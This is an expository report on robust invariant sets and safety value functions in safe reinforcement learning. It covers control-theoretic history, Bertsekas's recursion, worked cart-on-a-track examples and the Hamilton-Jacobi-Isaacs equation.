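# Robust invariant sets and safety value functions in safe reinforcement learning

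## Background: constraints that must hold at every moment

Safe reinforcement learning studies controllers that learn by trial and error but must respect limits, such as a car not hitting anything or a drone staying above the ground. Much of the field applies these limits to an average over many runs. Robust invariant sets and safety value functions come from a stricter tradition in control engineering, where a limit must hold at every moment of every run, whatever disturbance acts on the machine. Roughly, a robust invariant set is a set of permitted states that a controller can keep the system in forever, and a safety value function assigns each state a number that is non-negative exactly when the state is in the largest such set.

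### The system, its limits and the disturbance

At each time step the system is in a state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. A controller picks a control u from the available ones, a disturbance d from some bounded set acts as well, and the system moves to the next state

x' = f(x, u, d).

The disturbance represents everything the controller does not choose, including errors in f. For example, friction may be higher on the real machine than in the simulator, and an engineer can model the difference as an extra force at the contact points (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*). A policy π is a rule for choosing the control from the state, u = π(x). Random policies instead assign probabilities to controls.

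The constraint set contains all permitted states. A constraint function h describes this set, with h(x) ≥ 0 exactly when state x is permitted. When there are several limits, h is the smallest of their margins, so it is negative whenever any limit is violated. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) build h this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*. The sign convention is not universal, and in the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), a positive h means a violation.

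The running example is a cart on a straight track, which Li and colleagues used as a test case because a formula gives its exact invariant sets. Its state is the pair (x, v), position and speed (for the cart, x alone always means position). The limits are |x| ≤ 2 and |v| ≤ 2, so

h(x, v) = min{x + 2, 2 − x, v + 2, 2 − v}.

A time step lasts 0.005, and control and disturbance both add to the acceleration:

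x' = x + 0.005 v,  v' = v + 0.005 (u + d),  with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5.

The motor is thus twice as strong as the worst push against it.

The usual approach, in 1971 and today, is to treat the disturbance d as random noise and judge the controller by its average performance. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) instead assumes only that d lies in a known bounded set, and seeks controllers that succeed under the worst possible combination of disturbances. It describes this as a game in which the controller and "Nature" take turns, each with full knowledge of the earlier moves. The controller selects u and Nature then selects d, so d may depend on u but not the reverse. A guarantee that holds in this game holds for any disturbance within the bound, random or not. However, *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for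 Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) points out that the worst-case treatment lets an uncertain parameter jump between values at any instant, which may be excessively pessimistic for a quantity that is unknown but constant.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning finds a policy from experience. After every step the learner receives a reward r(x, u), a number that is high when the task is going well. It looks for the policy with the largest expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

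The value function of a policy gives, for each state, this expected sum when the system starts there. The Q-function, Q_r(x, u), gives the same sum when the first control is u and the policy takes over afterwards. (The subscript r marks the reward versions; the safety versions come later.) For the best policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q_r(x, u) = r(x, u) + γ E[ max over u' of Q_r(x', u') ],

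where E is the expectation over the next state x'. In words: the worth of a control is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation.

The unknown function appears on both sides of the equation. The standard way to find it is to start with any guess, substitute it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 it takes 459 passes to guarantee that the error is down to one percent of its initial value. With γ = 1, this bound does not guarantee that the error shrinks.

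Doing this exactly requires the function f, the probabilities of the disturbance, and a table with an entry for every state and control. In temporal-difference learning, the learner needs neither f nor the probabilities. It stores each transition it experiences as a record of state, control, reward and next state, and for each record it moves Q_r(x, u) a little towards r + γ max Q_r(x', u'). In large problems a neural network replaces the table, which makes the result an approximation of unknown quality.

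### Two meanings of "safe"

The commonest way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the setting just described, in which the next state depends, possibly at random, on the current state and control. The constrained version adds a cost c(x, u) and a limit ξ, and asks for the policy with the most reward among those with

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ ξ.

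Most methods for these processes work on such a cumulative cost, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this popularity to the cost having the same form as the reward, so one can combine the two into a single reward r − λc, with an adjustable weight λ, and run an ordinary algorithm on it. For some tasks, the total is also the right quantity to limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out, which depends on the energy used over the whole trip.

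By contrast, the rule against hitting another car depends only on the current state, not on history or chance, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) observe in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their other example is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface, because one wrong release makes the task fail permanently. For such cases they require the cost to stay below its limit on every transition, which in terms of h means h(x_t) ≥ 0 for every t.

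To see how much the two requirements differ, suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps, each step outside the limits has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per run (undiscounted, for simplicity) must not exceed 1. Under one policy, the cart stays within the limits in 98 of every 100 runs, but in the other two it runs off the end of the track and spends 40 steps outside the limits. The average cost is 2 × 40 / 100 = 0.8, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though it loses the cart in 2% of runs.

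Discounting can make this worse. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.0066, so a policy that crashes at step 500 in every run satisfies a discounted-cost limit of 0.01.

One can lower the limit. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of any violation during a run is at most the expected number of violating steps, so an undiscounted limit of 0.02 ensures that no more than 2 percent of runs fail. The inequality is loose, though. The policy above fails in exactly 2 percent of runs, but its expected count is forty times that limit.

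Li and colleagues go further and write that methods for constrained Markov decision processes cannot reach zero violation, because an expectation spreads the danger at one state over the whole trajectory. This is slightly too strong mathematically. If costs are never negative and the limit on expected cost is exactly zero, a policy that meets the limit violates the constraint with probability zero. The claim is fair in practice, though, because a neural network's estimate of an expected cost is hardly ever exactly zero, so the estimate ends up being compared with some small positive number.

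A constraint that applies "at every step" can take several forms. One of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare separately limits the expected cost at each time step, but this cost is still an average across runs. A stricter one requires the limit to hold at each step with probability 1. The robust requirement does not use probabilities and instead requires h(x_t) ≥ 0 for every t and every sequence of disturbances within the bound.

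### Permitted now and permitted for good

A controller that looks only one step ahead and refuses any control that leads out of the constraint set can't guarantee this requirement, because the cart needs distance to stop. Suppose the cart is at position 1.4, moving towards the end of the track at 2, and brakes as hard as the motor allows (u = −1). Without a disturbance, it decelerates at a rate of 1. Against the worst disturbance (d = +0.5), the rate is only 0.5, which doubles the braking distance.

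| Start (x, v) | h at the start | Rest position, d = 0 | Rest position, worst d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.5) | 0.6 | 1.53 | 1.65 |
| (1.4, 1.0) | 0.6 | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| (1.4, 1.5) | 0.5 | 2.53 | 3.65 |

All three starting states are well inside the limits, and h is nearly the same for each. The cart always stops in time from the slowest start and never from the fastest. At speed 1.0, the outcome depends on the disturbance. Under the worst push, the cart passes the end of the track at step 147 even with full braking from the first step, which is the best control available. h indicates no violation for the first 146 steps, and by the time a one-step check detects the problem, no control can prevent it.

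Adding a safety margin to h does not fix this. A cart standing still at position 1.9 has h = 0.1 and can stay on the track forever, since its motor can overcome any disturbance. The cart at (1.4, 1.0) has h = 0.6, but a bad enough disturbance will force it off the track. Any margin that excludes the second state also excludes the first. h does not account for the dynamics, which determine how far the cart will travel before the motor can stop it.

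*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) distinguishes instantaneous safety from persistent safety, and calls a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation. When there are disturbances, a state is unrecoverable if some admissible disturbance leads to an eventual violation under every policy. Li and colleagues conclude in the dual-robustness paper that a controller has to keep the state inside the maximal robust invariant set. This set is generally smaller than the constraint set, and the difficulty is finding its boundary.

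Whether a state is unrecoverable depends on its entire future, which reinforcement learning handles with value functions. An ordinary value function sums rewards or costs over time, but a constraint that must hold at every step is not a sum. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that such a constraint does not fit temporal-difference learning directly, and that no policy can satisfy it from an unrecoverable state. It instead uses a value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a theory much older than its use in machine learning.

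### Where the ideas came from

In their 1971 paper, Bertsekas and Rhodes studied how to keep a system inside a "target tube", a permitted region for each time step, over a finite number of steps. They had applications such as chemical processes and spacecraft re-entry in mind. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) then studied when feedback can hold an uncertain system in a region for all time. He showed that if this is possible from at least one state in the region, there is a largest set of starting states from which it is possible.

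A second line of work began in mathematics. Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, considered systems such as economies and evolving species, for which nobody can write down a complete model or forecast the environment. Optimal control picks the trajectory with the lowest cost, which presupposes a decision maker and some information about the future. Aubin proposed instead to keep every trajectory that obeys the constraints at each instant and discard the rest. This school introduced two names that are still in use: "viability kernel" for the largest invariant set without a disturbance, and "discriminating kernel" for the largest invariant set with one.

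Engineers stopped using the early methods for a while because, according to Blanchini and Miani's *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (2008), the computers of the time were too weak for them. By 1999 there was enough new work for a survey, Blanchini's *Set invariance in control*, which covered invariant sets in constrained control, robustness analysis and optimisation.

Mitchell and colleagues worked in continuous time and computed the complement, the states from which an opponent can force the system into an unsafe set. Their example is two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The dangerous region extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but barely behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards. They computed such regions by solving a partial differential equation on a grid, and released software that ran interactively for systems with up to three state variables and slowly for four or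 five.

That limit on dimension is the main reason the subject moved into reinforcement learning. Ganai and colleagues report that grid methods have handled at most six dimensions in practice, and they trace the change to Akametalu and co-workers in 2018 and Fisac and co-workers in 2019, who rewrote the safety value function as a Bellman recursion. Fisac's group learned the function without a model on systems of up to 18 dimensions, and others have since exceeded 100 by using laser scanner readings as the state. However, none of the seven model-free works that Ganai and colleagues tabulate handles an adversarial disturbance, which was the subject's starting point in 1971. The two 2023 papers by Li, Hu and colleagues restored the adversary to the learning problem. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from the game between control and disturbance,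 and it uses the discount factor that Fisac's group introduced.

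## Robust invariant sets and the largest one

### Three definitions

In a system with no control or disturbance, the current state x alone determines the next state, x' = f(x). A set S of states is invariant if f(x) lies in S for every x in S. A trajectory that starts in S therefore never leaves it.

For a system with control u and next state x' = f(x, u), a set S is controlled invariant if every state x in S has at least one available control u for which f(x, u) is also in S. Other controls may take the state out of S. The chosen control only has to work for one step, because the next state is also in S and has a suitable control of its own.

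With a disturbance as well, S is robust controlled invariant if

for every x in S, there is a control u such that, for every admissible d, f(x, u, d) lies in S.

A single u must work against all disturbances, because the controller has no advance information about which one will occur. Li and colleagues drop "controlled" from the name for simplicity, and this report uses "robust invariant set" in the same sense. For safety, S must also lie inside the constraint set K.

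Invariance is a property of a set, not of its individual states. Without a disturbance, the states in which the cart stands still on the track (v = 0 and |x| ≤ 2) form a controlled invariant set, because u = 0 keeps the cart where it is. With a disturbance, they do not form a robust invariant set, because for any u, some d makes u + d nonzero and the cart starts to move. The controller can still keep the cart on the track forever from each of these states, but proving this requires a larger set that also contains states in which the cart moves slowly.

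Once the policy is fixed, no choice of control remains, and the condition becomes stricter because every possible successor of every state in S must lie in S. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, call such a set robust positively invariant. *Robust Invariant Sets Computation for Switched Discrete-Time Polynomial Systems* (2018), also about systems without a control, uses "robust invariant set" for a set that a trajectory may leave as long as it stays in the permitted region. The two definitions give the same largest set but differ on which smaller sets qualify.

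### Why there is a largest set

Suppose S₁ and S₂ are robust invariant sets inside K, and x lies in their union, say in S₁. Then some control u keeps f(x, u, d) in S₁, and therefore in the union, for every d. The same argument works for any number of sets, including infinitely many, so the union of all robust invariant sets inside K is robust invariant. This union is Ω*, the maximal robust invariant set. It contains every other robust invariant set inside K, and it is unique because two such sets would have to contain each other. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) cover this point in a footnote of *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*. Ω* always exists partly because the empty set counts as robust invariant, so Ω* may be empty.

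The intersection of two controlled invariant sets may not be controlled invariant. For example, let x' = x + u, where u is either −1 or +1 and there is no disturbance. The sets {0, 1} and {−1, 0} are both controlled invariant, since the state can alternate between the two points in each. Their intersection {0} is not, because both controls move the state out of it. From 0, the state stays in {0, 1} only if u = +1 and in {−1, 0} only if u = −1.

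Ω* contains exactly the states from which a controller can respect the limits forever against every disturbance. If x is in Ω*, the controller can keep choosing controls that hold the state in Ω*, which lies inside K. Conversely, let W be the set of all states from which some control law succeeds. From a state in W, the successful law's first control must lead to W under every disturbance, because the law would fail from any state outside W. So W is robust invariant and lies inside Ω*. Bertsekas gave this proof in *Infinite Time Reachability* and used it to show that if a control law that changes over time can keep the state in K forever, a law that depends only on the current state can do it too. A learner can therefore use an ordinary policy u = π(x) without losing safety.

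The set also determines which controls are safe. At a state x in Ω*, let U*(x) be the set of controls u for which f(x, u, d) is in Ω* for every disturbance d. Rungger and Tabuada point out that any feedback law that enforces the constraints must take its controls from these sets. With a control outside U*(x), some disturbance can move the state out of Ω*, after which no policy can rule out a violation. A controller that chooses only from U*(x) is safe however it chooses among them, so someone maximising a reward wants Ω* and not just one safe policy.

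### Ω* and the sets around it

The constraint set K contains Ω* and usually more, as the braking cart showed. Every policy π also has an invariant set of its own, S^π, which contains the states from which π itself respects the limits forever against every disturbance. Li and colleagues order the three sets as

S^π ⊆ Ω* ⊆ K, for every policy π.

S^π can be much smaller than Ω*. For example, suppose a policy never switches the cart's motor on. Without a disturbance, S^π contains only the states where the cart is at rest. With a disturbance, S^π is empty, because a steady push eventually moves any cart off the track. A state outside S^π may therefore be safe under a better policy. When a learning method evaluates its current policy, a bad result may be due to the policy rather than the state.

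Control engineers also use a *minimal* robust invariant set in tube-based predictive control, which plans a path for a model without disturbance and uses a fixed feedback law to correct deviations from it. If the deviation e follows e' = Ae + d, where A is a matrix and d is the disturbance, then after many steps e equals the latest disturbance, plus A times the one before, plus A² times the one before that, and so on. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (Sun, Xue and Zhao, 2025) describes the minimal set as the set of all such infinite sums. This description requires A to be stable, so that the influence of old disturbances dies out.

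For example, let e' = 0.5e + d with |d| ≤ 0.5. Starting from e = 0, the effects of the disturbances can add up to at most 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so the minimal set is the interval from −1 to 1. If the limit is |e| ≤ 2, the maximal set is the interval from −2 to 2, since a deviation of 2 shrinks to at most 1.5 in one step. If the limit is |e| ≤ 0.9, the maximal set is empty, because even from e = 0, four disturbances of 0.5 in a row bring e to 0.9375. Wang and Axehill prove that for stable linear systems without a control choice, if the disturbance is bounded and K is closed, the maximal set is non-empty exactly when the minimal set fits inside K.

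A designer wants the minimal set to be small, because a larger set forces the planned path to stay farther from every limit. In one example by Sun and colleagues, the two state variables must each stay within ±2. The plan may use ±1.88 for one variable and ±1.57 for the other with a close estimate of the minimal set, but only ±1.35 for both with a crude round estimate.

The complement of Ω*, which Mitchell and colleagues computed for their two aircraft, is called the backward reachable tube of the failure states. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) state this relation for a closed K and continuous-time systems in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*. The tube includes the failure states and the permitted states from which an opponent can force a violation within some finite time. The word "tube" indicates that the violation may occur at any time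 up to the deadline, not only at the deadline.

### Removing the states that cannot be saved

The definition of Ω* as a union is of little help in finding it, since nobody can list all robust invariant sets. Bertsekas's recursion works from the outside instead. It starts with K₀ = K and computes

K_{n+1} = all x in K for which some u puts f(x, u, d) in K_n for every d.

K_n contains the states from which the controller can respect the limits for n steps whatever the opponent does, so the sets can only shrink as n grows. Going from K_n to K_{n+1} removes no state of Ω*, because from such a state some control keeps every successor in Ω*, and therefore in K_n.

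On the cart, the state (1.4, 1.0) fails at step 147 under the worst push, so the recursion removes it on pass 147. The set stops changing after about 800 passes, because a cart at top speed needs 4 seconds, or 800 steps, to stop against that push.

If K_{n+1} = K_n, every state in K_n has a control that keeps all successors in K_n. The set is then robust invariant, and since it also contains Ω*, it equals Ω*. The recursion need not reach this point, however. Take x' = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, |x| ≤ 2 and no disturbance. The best control pulls towards zero, so a state at distance |x| > 1 moves to distance 2|x| − 1. Working backwards from the limit 2 gives

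K₀: |x| ≤ 2,  K₁: |x| ≤ 1.5,  K₂: |x| ≤ 1.25,  K_n: |x| ≤ 1 + 1/2ⁿ.

Ω* is the interval |x| ≤ 1, and no K_n equals it. For example, K₆ still contains the state 1.01. From there, the excess over 1 doubles at every step, and the state passes the limit at step 7.

An unfinished recursion therefore gives an outer approximation, which may include states that cannot be kept safe forever. Rungger and Tabuada stress that the sets K_n are generally not invariant and that none of them yields a control law that is safe for all time. After 1,000 passes, the recursion gives the states that can be kept safe for 1,000 steps, which may be enough for a machine that runs for 500.

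### Surviving any number of steps is not surviving forever

If the recursion never stops, the intersection of all the K_n can be larger than Ω*. Suppose there is no disturbance, and at a state s the controller may pick any positive integer m, which takes the system to state m. The number then drops by one at every step, and state 0 violates the constraint. A controller that picks m = 10 survives for 10 steps, and one that picks m = 1,000,000 survives for a million. The controller can therefore survive any given number of steps from s, so s is in every K_n. But every choice eventually leads to state 0, so s is not in Ω*.

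From s, the controller can keep the system safe for any finite number of steps m by picking n = m, so s belongs to every K_m and to their intersection. But the system fails after n steps, whichever n the controller picks. No state can be kept safe forever, so Ω* is empty.

The mistake comes from swapping two quantifiers. A state is in the intersection if for every number of steps there is a suitable control, which may depend on that number, but it is in Ω* only if a single control works for all numbers of steps. Bertsekas describes the intersection as the region that is reachable for a finite but arbitrary number of steps. Wang and Axehill show that the problem cannot arise when there is no control to choose. In their systems every successor must lie in every K_n, and the order of two "for every" requirements doesn't matter.

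Bertsekas uses a compactness condition to ensure that the intersection of the K_n is robust invariant and so equals Ω*. The condition is that, from some n onwards, the pairs (x, u) for which all successors lie in K_n form a non-empty compact set. In ordinary finite-dimensional spaces, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its own limit points. For any state x in the intersection, each n has a set of controls that keep every successor in K_n. Each of these sets contains the next, and none is empty. Compact sets with these properties always have an element in common, so at least one control keeps every successor in all the K_n, and therefore in the intersection.

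In the countdown example, the corresponding sets of controls are {n ≥ 1}, {n ≥ 2}, {n ≥ 3} and so on, and no integer belongs to all of them. Writing the controls as 1/n makes the set of controls bounded, but it still doesn't contain its limit 0. If 0 were added as a control and the system behaved continuously, that control would lead to the limit of ever longer countdowns, a state from which the system never fails, so s would belong to Ω*.

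Bertsekas lists cases in which the condition holds. If the numbers of states and controls are finite, as in any computation on a digital computer, the recursion reaches Ω* after finitely many passes. The condition also holds for systems of the form x' = f(x, u) + d if f is continuous, K and the set of controls are compact, and no K_n becomes empty. The cart is a system of this kind. In these cases the K_n approach Ω*, meaning that any open set containing Ω* also contains every K_n from some n onwards. The theorem gives no bound on that n.

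### Who moves first

The definition lets the controller choose u before it knows d. The reverse order can give a different Ω*, as a system with three permitted states shows. Let

x' = x + u + d, with u and d each either −1 or +1,

and permit the integers −1, 0 and 1.

If the controller observes d before choosing u, it sets u = −d and the state never moves. All three states are safe, so Ω* = {−1, 0, 1}.

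If the controller must choose u before the opponent chooses d, state 0 is unsafe, even though it is the farthest from both limits. After u = +1 the opponent can play d = +1 and move the state to 2, and after u = −1 it can play d = −1 and move the state to −2. State 1 is still safe, because u = −1 leads to 1 or −1, depending on d. By symmetry, state −1 is safe with u = +1. Hence Ω* = {−1, 1}, and the recursion finds it in one pass.

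The condition has changed from "there is a u such that for every d" to the weaker "for every d there is a u". The weaker condition suits some problems. The literature on partial control, including *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (2015), studies systems in which a suitable control exists for each disturbance that occurs, so the controller may react to it. Assuming that the controller can react would be too optimistic for a robot that meets a gust of wind in the middle of a time step. In computations with a learned adversary, a mistake about which player sees the other's choice changes the invariant set, so the order is worth checking.

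### Turns without time steps

In continuous time the players do not take turns, so what each player knows when acting must be specified differently. The usual approach is to give the opponent a non-anticipative strategy, which assigns a disturbance signal to every possible control signal. If two control signals agree up to time s, the disturbances assigned to them must also agree up to time s. The opponent can thus react to the present and past control but not to the future one. An unsuitable class of strategies can leave the game ill-defined, as *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) shows for one pairing of strategies and controls.

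An opponent that reacts instantly can push the state across the edge of a closed set, even when the controller can keep the state as close to the set as it likes. Let the state be a single number that changes at the rate u + d, where the controller chooses u and the opponent chooses d, both between −1 and 1, and suppose only the state 0 is allowed. If the opponent plays d = +1 whenever u is zero or positive and d = −1 otherwise, the rate is never zero, so the state leaves 0 at once. But the controller can keep the state as close to 0 as it likes by switching rapidly between u = +1 and u = −1.

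Choi and colleagues therefore use a slightly relaxed definition. For every state in S, every non-anticipative strategy, every distance ε > 0 and every time T, some control signal must keep the state within ε of S until T. The set {0} in the example satisfies this definition. They note that the definition doesn't need ε and T when S is open.

*A Differential Game With One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) compares the relaxed condition with the exact one in a game where Ursula wants to reach a target and Victor, who has the controller's role, wants to avoid it. If "Victor has a spy" and knows what Ursula is playing, he can keep the state in the set exactly and forever. If Ursula has the spy, he can keep the state within any ε > 0 of the set for any finite time. The same closed sets satisfy both conditions, so the relaxation loses little. In the example, a controller who sees d plays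 u = −d, and the state stays at 0.

The result depends on Isaacs' condition, which requires that at each instant the best achievable rate of movement in any direction is the same whichever player chooses first. The condition holds whenever control and disturbance add together, as on the cart. They also add together in the three-state example, but the state there jumps by whole units, and the less favorable order of moves removes an entire state from the robust invariant set. In a system like the cart with very short time steps, the loss shrinks to a thin layer at the set's boundary.

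Other discrete-time facts also fail in continuous time. For example, *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) warns that a set left unchanged by the paper's recursion need not be controlled invariant.

### The cart's largest set

The continuous-time cart shows what Ω* looks like. Its position changes at the rate v and its speed at the rate u + d. If the disturbance d is at most δ in size, full braking slows the cart at a rate of at least a = 1 − δ, called its braking authority.

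A cart moving right at speed v and slowing at the rate a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). This suggests that a permitted state with v ≥ 0 is safe exactly when

x + v²/(2a) ≤ 2,

and, by symmetry, that one with v < 0 is safe exactly when x − v²/(2a) ≥ −2.

These states are safe because full braking keeps the left-hand side of the inequality from increasing while the cart moves right. That side changes at the rate v + v(u + d)/a. With full braking, u = −1, so u + d is at most −1 + δ = −a, and the rate is at most v − v = 0. The cart therefore stops at or before position 2, and the motor, which is stronger than any push, can then turn it back. Braking also lowers the speed, so the cart stays within the speed limit.

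All other states with v ≥ 0 are unsafe. If the opponent pushes with d = +δ throughout, the cart slows at a rate of at most a whatever the controller does, so it travels at least v²/(2a) before stopping and passes position 2. The case v < 0 is symmetric.

With δ = 0.5 the left-hand side is x + v², which for the three starts in the braking table equals the rest position under the worst push. Only the slowest of them is in Ω*. (A time step of 0.005 moves the boundary by about 0.005 at most.)

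At velocity v ≥ 0, the safe positions run from −2 to 2 − v²/(2a), an interval of length 4 − v²/(2a). Integrating this length from v = 0 to v = 2 gives an area of 8 − 4/(3a), and the states with v < 0 add the same area.

| Set | Condition for v ≥ 0 | Area | Share of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint set K | x ≤ 2 | 16 | 100% |
| Ω* without disturbance | x + v²/2 ≤ 2 | 13.33 | 83% |
| Ω* with disturbance up to 0.5 | x + v² ≤ 2 | 10.67 | 67% |
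| Set of a policy that brakes at 75%, same disturbance | x + 2v² ≤ 2 | 7.54 | 47% |

Even without a disturbance, a sixth of the permitted states cannot be saved, and a push half as strong as the motor raises this to a third. The last row is for a policy that brakes with three quarters of the motor's force and then holds the cart in place. Against the worst push, it slows the cart at a rate of only 0.25, so it cannot guarantee safety for almost a third of Ω*, although another policy could.

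On the curved part of the boundary, x + v² = 2 with v > 0, the cart's only safe control is full braking. If the worst push continues while it brakes, the cart follows the curve to the end of the track and arrives with speed zero. Any weaker push lets it move back into the interior. Rufus Isaacs, a founder of the theory of such games, called surfaces of this kind semi-permeable, because each player can prevent the state from crossing in one direction. Cardaliaguet proves an approximate version for boundaries that are not smooth: wherever the boundary of Ω* lies in the interior of K, an opponent can hold the state arbitrarily close to that boundary for some time, even against a controller that always keeps the state in K.

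The cart's set follows from a formula for stopping distance. Few systems have such a formula, so for the rest the safety value function V* defines the set.

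## The safety value function and why its sign decides membership

For the cart, a stopping distance decided which states belong to Ω*. A more general method starts by computing how low h falls when the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance acts as badly as possible. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, trace this step to Isaacs, who distinguished games of kind, which a player wins or loses, from games of degree, in which the players compete over a number. A pursuit is a game of kind if all that matters is whether the pursuer catches the evader. It becomes a game of degree if the pursuer tries to minimise the closest distance they reach and the evader tries to maximise it. The pursuer wins the first game when that distance falls below the capture radius, and optimal play in the second game is also optimal in the first. In safety problems, h takes the place of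 the distance.

### From one trajectory to the best controller

The value of a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … is the smallest h along it, min over t of h(x_t). It is non-negative exactly when every state on the trajectory is permitted. Unlike a sum of costs, it depends only on the worst moment, and no amount of safe driving before or after can make up for that moment. (On an endless trajectory h may approach a lowest value without reaching it. "Min" then means the greatest lower bound, and "max" below means the least upper bound where no maximum exists.)

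A policy π for the controller, a policy μ for the disturbance and a starting state x together fix one trajectory. Li and colleagues write V^{π,μ}(x) for its value and build two further functions from it:

V^π(x) = min over μ of V^{π,μ}(x),

V*(x) = max over π of V^π(x).

V^π measures the safety of one controller under the disturbance that is worst for it, and V*, the safety value function, measures the safety of the state itself. For example, suppose the cart is at position 1 with speed 0.8, the disturbance can push it with a force of up to 0.5, and π is the policy that brakes with three quarters of the motor's force.

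| Quantity | Controller | Push | Rest position | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| V^{π,μ} | brakes at 75% | none | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| V^π | brakes at 75% | worst | 2.28 | −0.28 |
| V* | brakes fully | worst | 1.64 | 0.36 |

In a trial run without any push, π would appear safe, with a margin of 0.57. Under the worst push, the same policy lets the cart overshoot the end of the track by 0.28. The state is still safe because a better policy stops the cart with 0.36 to spare.

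The controller gains nothing by choosing actions at random. Li and colleagues define the value of a random policy by the worst trajectory that can occur, not the average one. Replacing a random choice with one of its possible outcomes can only remove trajectories, so it cannot lower the value.

### Why the sign decides

Suppose x is in Ω*. Then some policy π keeps the state in Ω* forever against every disturbance. Since Ω* lies inside the constraint set, h is non-negative at every step, so V^π(x) ≥ 0. Hence V*(x) ≥ V^π(x) ≥ 0.

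Conversely, suppose V*(x) ≥ 0 and some policy π achieves this value, so that V^π(x) = V*(x). Then h is never negative on any trajectory that starts at x under π, whatever the disturbance does. So π respects the limits forever from x, and Ω* contains every state from which a policy can do that. Together the two directions give

Ω* = {x : V*(x) ≥ 0}.

If V*(x) > 0, the second direction holds even when no policy achieves the maximum, because some policy comes close enough to V*(x) to have a positive value itself. If V*(x) = 0 and no policy achieves the maximum, the second direction can fail. Suppose that at a permitted state s the controller may pick any positive integer n, which moves the system to a state with h = −1/n, where it stays. Every choice violates the constraint, but the violation can be arbitrarily small, so V*(s) = 0 although s is not in Ω*.

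This cannot happen if the number of controls is finite, or if f and h are continuous and the sets of controls and disturbances are compact. The second case follows from the same argument about nested compact sets that justified the recursion for Ω*. The disturbance needs no such condition, because a greatest lower bound is non-negative exactly when every value is.

### The equation for V*

The smallest h on a trajectory is either h at the start or the smallest h on the rest of it. For a fixed pair of policies this gives V^{π,μ}(x) = min{h(x), V^{π,μ}(x')}, where x' is the next state. When both players choose freely, the game begins afresh at x', and from there it is worth V*(x') regardless of how the state got there. The controller therefore picks the control whose worst successor has the highest V*:

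V*(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V*(f(x, u, d)) }.

The term h(x) is outside the maximum because neither player can change the current state. The safety equation takes a minimum where the Bellman equation for rewards takes a sum, and it uses the worst disturbance instead of an expectation.

The earlier three-state example, x' = x + u + d with u and d each −1 or +1, illustrates the equation. Let h(x) = 1.5 − |x|, which permits the states −1, 0 and 1. From 1 or −1, the controller can keep the state in {−1, 1}, where h = 0.5, so V*(1) = V*(−1) = 0.5. From 0, the opponent can always force the state to 2 or −2, where h = −0.5. The controller can prevent anything worse by steering back towards zero, so V*(0) = −0.5. State 0 therefore has the highest h but is the only permitted state with a negative V*.

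For the cart, the best policy at v ≥ 0 is full braking. With braking authority a, and ignoring the small effect of the time step,

V*(x, v) = min{ 2 − v, x + 2, 2 − x − v²/(2a) }.

The first two terms are margins at the start, which improve as the cart brakes and moves right. The third is the distance to the end of the track when the cart stops. At position 0.5 and speed 1.5, h is 0.5. Without a disturbance (a = 1), V* is 0.375. With pushes of up to 0.5 (a = 0.5), V* is −0.75, so the worst push carries the cart 0.75 past the end. The states with V* ≥ 0 form the same set as the stopping-distance argument gives.

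### The same equation in continuous time

In continuous time, f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes, and the opponent uses a non-anticipative strategy. V* is the minimum over strategies of the maximum over control signals of the lowest h. The opponent keeps the advantage in information even though the minimum comes first, because a strategy is a rule for reacting to the control.

During a short time Δ the state moves from x to about x + Δf. V* then changes by about Δ ∇V*·f, where the gradient ∇V* lists the slopes of V* along each state variable. Putting this into the discrete equation and subtracting V*(x) from both sides gives

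0 = min{ h(x) − V*(x), max over u of min over d of ∇V*(x)·f(x, u, d) }.

The factor Δ drops out because it does not affect the sign of the second term. The result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality, which requires both terms to be non-negative and at least one to be zero.

The first term is non-negative because the minimum includes the present value of h, so V* cannot exceed h. The second term is the rate at which V* changes along the trajectory when both players act optimally. If V* is below h, the minimum of h lies ahead on the trajectory, and V* stays constant while the state approaches it. If V* equals h, h is at its minimum now, and V* may rise afterwards.

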